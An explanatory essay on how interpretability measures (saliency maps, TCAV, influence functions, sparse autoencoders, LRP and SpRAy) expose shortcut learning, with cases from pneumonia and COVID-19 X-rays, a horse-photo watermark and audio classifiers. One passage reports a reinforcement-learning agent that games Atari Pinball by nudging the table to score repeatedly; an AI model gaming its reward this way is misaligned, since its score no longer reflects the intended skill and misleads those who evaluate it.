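# Using interpretability measures to validate and improve machine learning models

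## How a model passes its tests for the wrong reason

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Given many X-rays labelled with diagnoses, a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its outputs match the diagnoses. Developers then test how often the model is right on images they kept out of training. Interpretability measures are numbers, rankings or descriptions that show what a model relies on or represents internally. Engineers and researchers use them to check that a model solves the problem its builders had in mind, and not simply whatever earns a high score on the available data. They also use them to choose between models and to correct faulty ones.

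Medical imaging provides a clear example of the problem these measures are meant to catch. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. After training on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, the network scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

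The network's AUC was 0.931 on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images, higher than on Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) or NIH images alone (0.733). It did better on the mixture because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia diagnosis, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Anyone who can tell the two hospitals apart can therefore rank most patients correctly. Sorting the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

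A second network, trained only to identify which hospital system an image came from, was right on 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping the corners would not have hidden the source, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, most regions were enough on their own to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

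Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network was actually identifying the hospital, as other networks can. They built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the rate of pneumonia at each site. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. The internal rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The drop in Indiana is weaker evidence, because Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap. Pooling the original data made the internal score a poor guide to the external one, but it did not make the network worse in Indiana, where networks trained on a single hospital system scored only 0.725 and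 0.756.

The hospital's signature is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but is not part of the intended problem. Other writers call it a spurious signal, or a Clever Hans cue, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that several research communities pursue the same goal under different names and mostly cite their own members.

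### Why the test set misses it

Suppose there are 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, and a hospital tag appears on the images of 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A rule that ignores the lungs and answers "sick" whenever it finds a tag, and "healthy" otherwise, would be right about the 450 tagged sick patients and the 450 untagged healthy ones, for an accuracy of 90%.

Developers normally make a test set by setting aside a random sample of the data they collected. The sample has the same proportions of tagged and untagged patients as the rest, so the rule scores about 90% there too. A bigger test set would only measure that 90% more precisely. At a hospital where the tag is unrelated to illness, the same share *t* of sick and healthy patients has it. The rule correctly classifies a share *t* of the sick patients and 1 − *t* of the healthy ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy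 is 50%, no better than chance, whatever *t* is.

Suppose a competing model bases its predictions on the lungs and is right 88% of the time at every hospital. On the ordinary test set, it scores two points lower than the tag rule, so a developer who chooses by score picks the wrong model. Delzer and Bender observe that the data used to choose between models often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so the score stays inflated through every stage of development and falls only after release.

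One remedy is to stop averaging. The toy patients fall into four groups, by illness and by tag, and the tag rule gets 100% of the tagged sick and untagged healthy patients right and 0% of the other two groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

The tag rule's worst-group accuracy is zero. Real networks seldom rely so completely on one cue, but the gap between their average and worst-group accuracy can be large. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land so that waterbirds mostly appeared on water. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but 60.0% on its worst group. On a collection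 of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and hair colour was correlated with gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Accuracy on the *training* images was near perfect in every group, so it would not have revealed the fault.

Worst-group accuracy remains a standard measure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses it both to report results and to decide when to stop training. But someone must already suspect the tag to know which groups to form. The groups in which the tag misleads are also small. A test set of 100 patients from the toy hospital would include about five untagged sick patients, so changing one prediction would move that group's accuracy by 20 points. The mix of cases within a group can also change. In the same paper, a competing method that scored slightly better on the original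 data lost about 34.7% when the minority group contained a different mix.

### Equal scores, different models

Training produced the tag rule because it scored better on the data. A subtler problem would arise if the lung-reading model also scored 90%. The test set would then give no reason to prefer either model, and training might produce one or the other by accident. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. A training pipeline (the data, the type of model and the procedure that fits it) is underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same score on held-back data from the same source.

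Epidemic models provide a simple example. In the early weeks of an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. A β of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with two infectious days, so both fit the data equally well. But the standard model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and under 5% with the second.

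D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test set, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test did little to predict its rank on the pixelated images.

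Similar differences appeared among ten networks for grading eye disease that were identical except for the random starting point of their final training stage. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth.

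Researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are, then measured how closely each version's associations between professions and women followed American employment statistics. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, while scores on the task itself stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The same pipeline thus produced some models that relied heavily on gender associations as a shortcut and others that relied on them much less.

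The evidence is uneven across applications. For a classifier of skin conditions, only one of four skin types showed variation that looked like more than sampling noise, and D'Amour and colleagues treat that analysis as exploratory. Still, it seems safe to say that models with equal test scores can have real differences. Choosing between them requires other information. D'Amour and colleagues favour stress tests, which compare results across subgroups, use data from a changed source, or edit single inputs to see whether the output changes when it should not. Interpretability measures are the other candidate, and they use information about the model's internal workings or training data as well as its answers.

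### What the measures compute

Let *F(x)* be the score a model gives to some class, such as "sick", for an input *x*, and let *xᵢ* be one part of that input, such as a pixel. The oldest measure of the group is the input gradient:

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The partial derivative of the score with respect to pixel *i* is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. In a linear model, this is the pixel's coefficient. Drawing the derivatives for every pixel as a picture produces a saliency map, the usual way to display an attribution (a number for each part of the input indicating how much it contributed to the output).

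The gradient has a blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only thing that raised the output. Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline *x′*, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

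$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's score for an input and its score for a baseline, *F(x)* − *F(x′)*, among the parts of the input. The attributions always sum to this difference, a property called completeness. In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it.

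Pixels are an awkward unit for a person with a suspicion about, say, hospital tags. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a concept score called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). An analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. Both sets go through the network, and the analyst records the activations, the list of numbers that one of its internal layers produces for each picture. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, *v*, stands for the concept. The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept is the slope of the class score in that direction, and the TCAV score counts how often the slope is positive:

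$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs}}$$

Here *f(x)* is the layer's activations and *hₖ* is the class score computed from them. A score of 0.9 for "tag" and "sick" would mean that, for 90% of the sick patients' images, moving the activations slightly towards "tag" raises the class score for "sick". Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction *v*, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The score measures how often the effect is positive, not how large it is, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can get a perfect 1.

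Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data. For a training example *z* and a test example, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compute

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where *L* is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), θ the model's parameters and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The result estimates how the error on the test example would change if *z* counted for slightly more in training. Multiplied by −1/*n*, with *n* the number of training examples, it approximates the effect of deleting *z* and training again, without the expense of doing so. The derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters on a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface, which deep networks do not have. Koh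 and Liang found close agreement with real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits and argue that the estimates stay useful for neural networks.

In the formula above, a positive value means that a training example makes the test error worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction. In the hospital case, an engineer would look at the training images that most supported a "sick" prediction and might notice that they all had tags.

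Sparse autoencoders came later and serve mainly for language models. Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that cuts across many of them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small extra network to recover such directions. It takes an activation vector *x*, turns it into a longer list of coefficients *c*, and rebuilds *x* from them:

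$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many coefficients at once. As a result, each row of *M*, called a feature, becomes a direction that is active on only a few inputs. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it from the activations mostly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as expected.

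Unlike TCAV concepts, these features are not named in advance. A person or another language model has to label them afterwards, and the labels vary in quality. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature would be active on other text. For the first five features in their list, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The advantage over older ways of splitting up activations almost disappeared in the model's final layer. Current versions, such as the one in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), use separate weights to encode and decode activations and extend to millions of features, but they still balance reconstruction against sparsity in the same way.

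### Agreement with experts and agreement with the model

A saliency map is a picture, and comparing thousands of pictures calls for a number. The common choice is intersection over union (IoU). An expert outlines the region that matters, as in the medical images with hand-drawn masks that Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, worked with. The analyst keeps only the map's strongest pixels and divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together:

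$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two 100-pixel regions share 20 pixels, together they cover 180, so their IoU is 20/180, or 0.11. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) uses the customary threshold of 0.5 to separate good overlap from bad. To reach it, the two regions would have to share 67 pixels, which is more than half of each.

The overlap score also doesn't show how the map and the expert's region differ. A 20-pixel map that lies entirely inside the expert's 100-pixel region scores only 0.2, even though every pixel is in the right place. For this reason, *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, which compares saliency maps with radiologists' annotations, also reports the share of the expert's region that the map covers (20% here) and the share of the map that falls inside that region (100%). All three figures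 depend on the cut-off the analyst sets for a "strong" pixel.

IoU against an expert's mask measures a saliency map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes these two qualities, which researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people or, for a saliency map, how well it matches what an expert would point to. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model uses.

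Suppose a model follows the tag rule, and its maps are scored by their overlap with an expert's outline of the lungs. A faithful map highlights the tag and scores zero, while a method that highlights the middle of every picture, whatever the model, scores fairly well. A low score can therefore come from a bad model or a bad map, and a high score from a good model or a map that makes a bad one look good. An analyst needs grounds to trust the map before using its overlap with the lungs to draw conclusions about the model.

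Asking users does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help people decide when to trust the model, even though they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

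The usual test is erasure. The analyst deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the output changes, or keeps only those parts and checks that it does not. But an image with parts deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical requirements such as completeness because no experiment they considered could separate problems caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, with different tests giving conclusions that vary by task and model.

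Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, since any simplified account of a large network will be wrong somewhere. That seems the sensible standard for practical work. One way to apply it is to add a cue to the training data as a shortcut, so that the experimenters know what the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with a hospital tag in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

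### The validation loop

Builders train a model, measure it, then accept, reject or change it, and repeat the process. An interpretability measure can serve three purposes in this validation loop: diagnosing a fault, choosing between models, and changing a model. Each purpose requires different things of the measure, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

An interpretability measure can help diagnose a fault only if it is faithful enough on the model at hand and a person recognises the fault in what it shows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare interpretability methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray finds a fracture and a heart monitor finds an irregular rhythm, but neither amounts to understanding a patient's health. In their workflow, researchers and users define a narrow problem, select a method, and then test whether the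 method solves that problem. "Find out whether the model detects tennis rackets by looking for the player" has about the right scope, while "debug the model" is too broad. They add that the team should first check whether a simpler tool would be enough, since in some studies of people working with AI advice, the model's confidence has compared well with dedicated explanations.

Choosing between models requires a measure that is comparable across models and correlates with performance on out-of-distribution data, which is data gathered under conditions unlike those of training. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a perfectly faithful map may show that two networks both rely on the lungs without showing which reads them better. When the shortcut is known, worst-group accuracy can also be used to compare models, so an interpretability measure needs some advantage over it. One advantage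 might be that the necessary data is easier to collect. Worst-group accuracy requires diagnosed patients from the rare groups, such as sick people without a tag, while a TCAV score for "tag" requires images of the suspected class and a few dozen pictures of tags, which need not come from patients with a known diagnosis.

The most ambitious use of interpretability measures is to change the model. Delzer and Bender describe methods that add corrected examples to the training data, suppress the direction that represents the shortcut inside the network, or add a penalty to the training objective when the model is sensitive to the shortcut. The penalty makes the measure part of the objective, so training favours any adjustment that lowers the penalty, including ones that make the saliency map look right while the network still uses the tag. To check whether the network has stopped using the tag,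 a builder needs to evaluate the finished model with a held-out measure, one that was not used in training.

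## The case for auditing models with explanations

A test score counts right answers regardless of how the model reached them, so supporters of auditing with explanations conclude that someone also has to examine how it did so. Worst-group accuracy can expose a shortcut only if someone already suspects it. A person who sees a hospital tag highlighted on an attribution map, however, may recognise a fault that nobody was looking for.

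The best-known demonstration is *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds the summary to a simple classifier. Both scored well on the test set.

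To see what each model used, the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that starts from the output score and works backwards through the model. At each layer, it divides the relevance *Rⱼ* of a unit *j* among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions *zᵢⱼ*:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score. With integrated gradients, they add up to the output score minus the baseline's score.

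On horse pictures, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The tags had gone unnoticed because people rarely look through a whole dataset of this size.

The researchers then edited the pictures, using the map to decide what to change. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the network's. The classifier had correctly labelled a picture of a Ferrari as a car, but it switched to "horse" when the researchers added a tag. The edits are the most convincing part of the evidence because they show the fault even to someone who distrusts LRP.

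### Sorting thousands of maps

Reading maps one at a time is slow, and someone who checks a small sample can miss a shortcut that affects few images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a whole class:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small, uniform size, which makes them quicker to compare.
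3. Group the maps by spectral clustering. This technique links maps that resemble each other and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero.
4. Look for a jump in the eigenvalues, called an eigengap. Real groups are loosely linked, so the values might run 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.4, which suggests four groups. A person then inspects the images and maps in each group.

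Because SpRAy clusters the maps rather than the photographs, it groups images by what the model used, even when the predictions are identical. It sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse images into four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other features of riding scenes in another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. SpRAy cannot determine which of these are faults. A person has to decide whether hurdles, for example, are an acceptable clue to a horse, because that depends on the intended problem.

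The researchers already knew about the tag from individual maps, so finding it again was a check on the method. The method also revealed a problem with aeroplanes that manual inspection of maps from all 20 classes had missed. The deep network, which had looked sound on horses, accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. A large eigengap for "aeroplane" led the researchers to a group of images in which the network relied on the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

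LRP also exposed a shortcut in a network that scores higher than human players at Atari Pinball. After the network had trained for a long time, the LRP maps no longer highlighted the flippers. The network had learned to move the ball near a high-scoring switch and then nudge the table so that the ball crossed the switch repeatedly. The game's software allows this, but a physical machine would soon register a tilt and end the turn, so the network's score did not measure skill at pinball as people play it.

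Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, repeated the SpRAy analysis of horse images with public tools. The maps for birds formed one fairly even cloud, while those for horses included several small outlying clusters, and the images in one of these all had a copyright watermark. Anders and colleagues recommend checking small outlying clusters in particular, since they may come from a cue that only some of the training images share. The approach depends on contrast between images with and without the cue, so it can fail when few images in a class lack it.

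### The COVID-19 X-ray models

The horse tag was a curiosity in a benchmark, but detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays has medical consequences. In 2020, research groups were reporting high accuracy for networks that did this. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models from similar data. Their positive cases were 408 X-rays from an online repository that gathered images from scientific publications and websites. Their negative cases came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used for pneumonia.

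Every positive image in this dataset came from one source and every negative image from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. The confounding was weaker in the pneumonia data, where the disease was only more common at one hospital.

The networks performed well on new images from the two sources they had trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers expected fewer shortcuts from the Spanish data because its positive and negative cases came from one region, but networks trained on it also did well on images from the same source and poorly on images from elsewhere. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease,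 which makes it unlikely that a difference in labelling caused the drop.

The external test revealed a problem but not its cause, so DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of relying on one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the tokens that mark the left or right side of the body. These markers differed in style between the two sources. The maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations found only in the online repository, along with the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

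To check the finding about the markers, the researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray and measured the change in the network's log odds of COVID-19. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280, and the negative image's rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. The reported p-values imply that none of these patches had a larger effect than the marker in the positive image, and that four did in the negative image. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

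These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker can dominate a prediction, but not how many predictions depend on one. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to their new class, so the network had changed most of the features they relied on.

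DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at another hospital may not be enough, because some shortcuts work there too. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones, and the difference in patient positioning was present in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 at two hospitals, a network that recognises men will do better than chance at both. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. They did not measure that share directly but inferred it from the half that disappeared at new hospitals and the shortcuts that could explain part of the rest. Still, the possibility of a shared shortcut is a serious reason to look inside a model that has passed an external test, and the researchers regard explanations as a prerequisite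 for clinical use.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on general data, and add a small classifier for their own task. A shortcut in the foundation model can then spread to every task built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in models trained without task labels. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

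A model of this kind has no "sick" or "horse" score to explain. It turns an image *x* into a list of numbers Φ(*x*), and the dot product of two such lists measures how similar the model makes two images. Kauffmann and colleagues used an extension of LRP called BiLRP, which divides that similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\otimes \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

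For each number *k* in the list, the method multiplies each region's relevance in one image by each region's relevance in the other, then adds up the products. If a printed label contributes 3 to a number in one X-ray and 2 to the same number in another, that pair of labels gets 6 for that number.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP, a model adapted to medical images with their captions, treated pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because both contained text. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a respectable balanced accuracy of 88.6% (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases). It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from the online repository as positive. That subgroup had only 25 test images, so the percentage is rough. BiLRP pointed to the problem without any record of where the images came from, whereas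 comparing results by source required that record.

BiLRP showed that CLIP, a general model of images and text, treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every picture in a truck-recognition test, so that it no longer distinguished the classes, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not respond to the logo but did respond to people in pictures of fish. On a rebalanced set of fish pictures that all included people, accuracy fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points for classifiers built on these models.

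In one example from factory inspection, a simple detector flags a product as defective if its photograph differs enough from photographs of sound products. LRP showed that the detector relied partly on fine-grained detail in irrelevant areas, including the background. The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail. The share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, although image quality had improved. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the images at the input raised it to 0.93.

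In the truck and factory cases, Kauffmann and colleagues used the explanation to predict when the model would fail, and it failed as predicted. However, they designed these tests after seeing the explanations, so the results confirm particular faults but do not show how often an auditor using BiLRP would find faults or raise false alarms.

### Turning explanations into named suspects

A method published in September 2026 comes closer to measuring that rate. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe an audit that produces a short list of words instead of many maps. They silence parts of a recording, 100 milliseconds at a time, to find which moments affect the classifier's output, and keep the most important tenth of them. Six audio-language models describe what can be heard in those moments. A text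 model then condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into recurring concepts, and the researchers keep a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

The researchers tested the method on classifiers trained with sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. Four of five classifiers did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was absent, which is evidence that they had learned a shortcut. Recall for the sound of liquid, for instance, fell from 0.847 to 0.579 without the female speech that had accompanied it in training. (Recall here averages the share of target and of other recordings that the classifier gets right.)

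The audit identified the shortcut in three of the four cases: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquid. For birds recorded in wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to follow up by listening. The fifth classifier had trained on dogs with ticking clocks but had not learned to rely on the clocks, and the audit correctly left clocks off its list. Some of the listed concepts were wrong, such as "explosion" for dense applause. Four learned shortcuts are a small sample, but none of the lists for classifiers trained on clean recordings included the accompanying sound. That comparison makes this better evidence than a collection of striking maps.

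Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) extend the idea behind SpRAy for images in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They compare the audited model's maps with those of two reference models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to recognise a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. They treat regions that the audited model shares with the attribute model, after allowing for the balanced one, as evidence of a shortcut. In chest X-rays, these regions lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs. Grouping the images by these patterns also helps an auditor decide where to look, because the fifth of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over a fifth of the errors. But the auditor has to name the attribute in advance, so the method loses the main advantage of an open-ended search. Achara and colleagues also caution that their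 masking tests, like other erasure tests, are not conclusive.

### How practitioners use explanations

Developers have long been the main users of these methods. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. They found that most of the explanation tools in use served engineers debugging their own models, and few reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

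More recent medical projects use explanations in a similar way. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* (2024) added saliency maps to its checks because of DeGrave and colleagues' warning about external tests. The maps responded to hazy patches and nodules in the lungs, as the team hoped. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) used two kinds of map for the same network. The coarser kind mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. The finer kind also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which the paper describes as possible shortcuts. The coarser maps alone might therefore have been too reassuring.

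Both projects relied on people inspecting selected images. Shared Interest (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) is a method that makes this inspection more systematic. For each image, it compares the salient region with the region a person marked as relevant by measuring their intersection over union (IoU) and the share of each region that lies inside the other.

Combining these scores with whether the model was right gives eight recurring patterns. An auditor looking for shortcuts would start with correct answers whose maps barely overlap the human region. These would include pictures from the horse classifier that relied on a tag. Wrong answers whose maps match the human region need a different response, because the model used the right part of the image but misread it.

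Sorting by these scores lets an auditor examine a whole dataset and makes it harder to pick only favorable examples. The scores still measure plausibility, so they inherit any error in the saliency method. They also require someone to mark the relevant region in every image, and a shortcut inside that region would count as agreement.

### What counts as a good audit

Two position papers from May 2026 make a general argument for this practice. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluation should cover a model's mechanism as well as its output, because two models with identical scores can work in very different ways, one sound and one fragile. They add that claims about a mechanism must be falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible across training runs and small changes to the input, and able to correctly predict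 untested cases.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose an analyst finds a neuron that is active for doctors and causes the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might represent either profession or gender. If it represents profession, the model is inferring gender from a job, which is a bias, whereas a gender neuron would only pass on a gender the model inferred from something else. Both interpretations will hold up on similar data, so telling them apart requires sentences that separate profession from gender.

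The horse tag meets much of this standard. "The classifier relies on the tag" is a claim that cutting out the tag could have refuted, and it correctly predicted what would happen to the Ferrari. The heatmap alone would have met much less of it. Lee and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that heatmaps often help researchers form intuitions without committing them to anything testable. They are equally frank about other methods, and their own assessment finds none that meets all three conditions:

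| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict through concepts chosen by people | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of its input | No | No | No |
| Probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can read a property from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

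One of the paper's examples against sparse autoencoders is a feature for refusing requests. Researchers found it in a model's activations on chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. An auditor who had relied on that feature would have been wrong about the same model in a different setting. The paper therefore argues only that interpretation could serve as evaluation if the methods became good enough.

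Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, instead ask what decision someone made because of an explanation, and whether that decision improved anything outside interpretability research. They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it demonstrates the benefit. A suggestion that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both. An example that rates high is a study that used influence functions to find harmful training examples for a robot, and then matched or beat the best previous results with a third of the data. Lee and Barez are authors of both papers, so the two are not independent endorsements.

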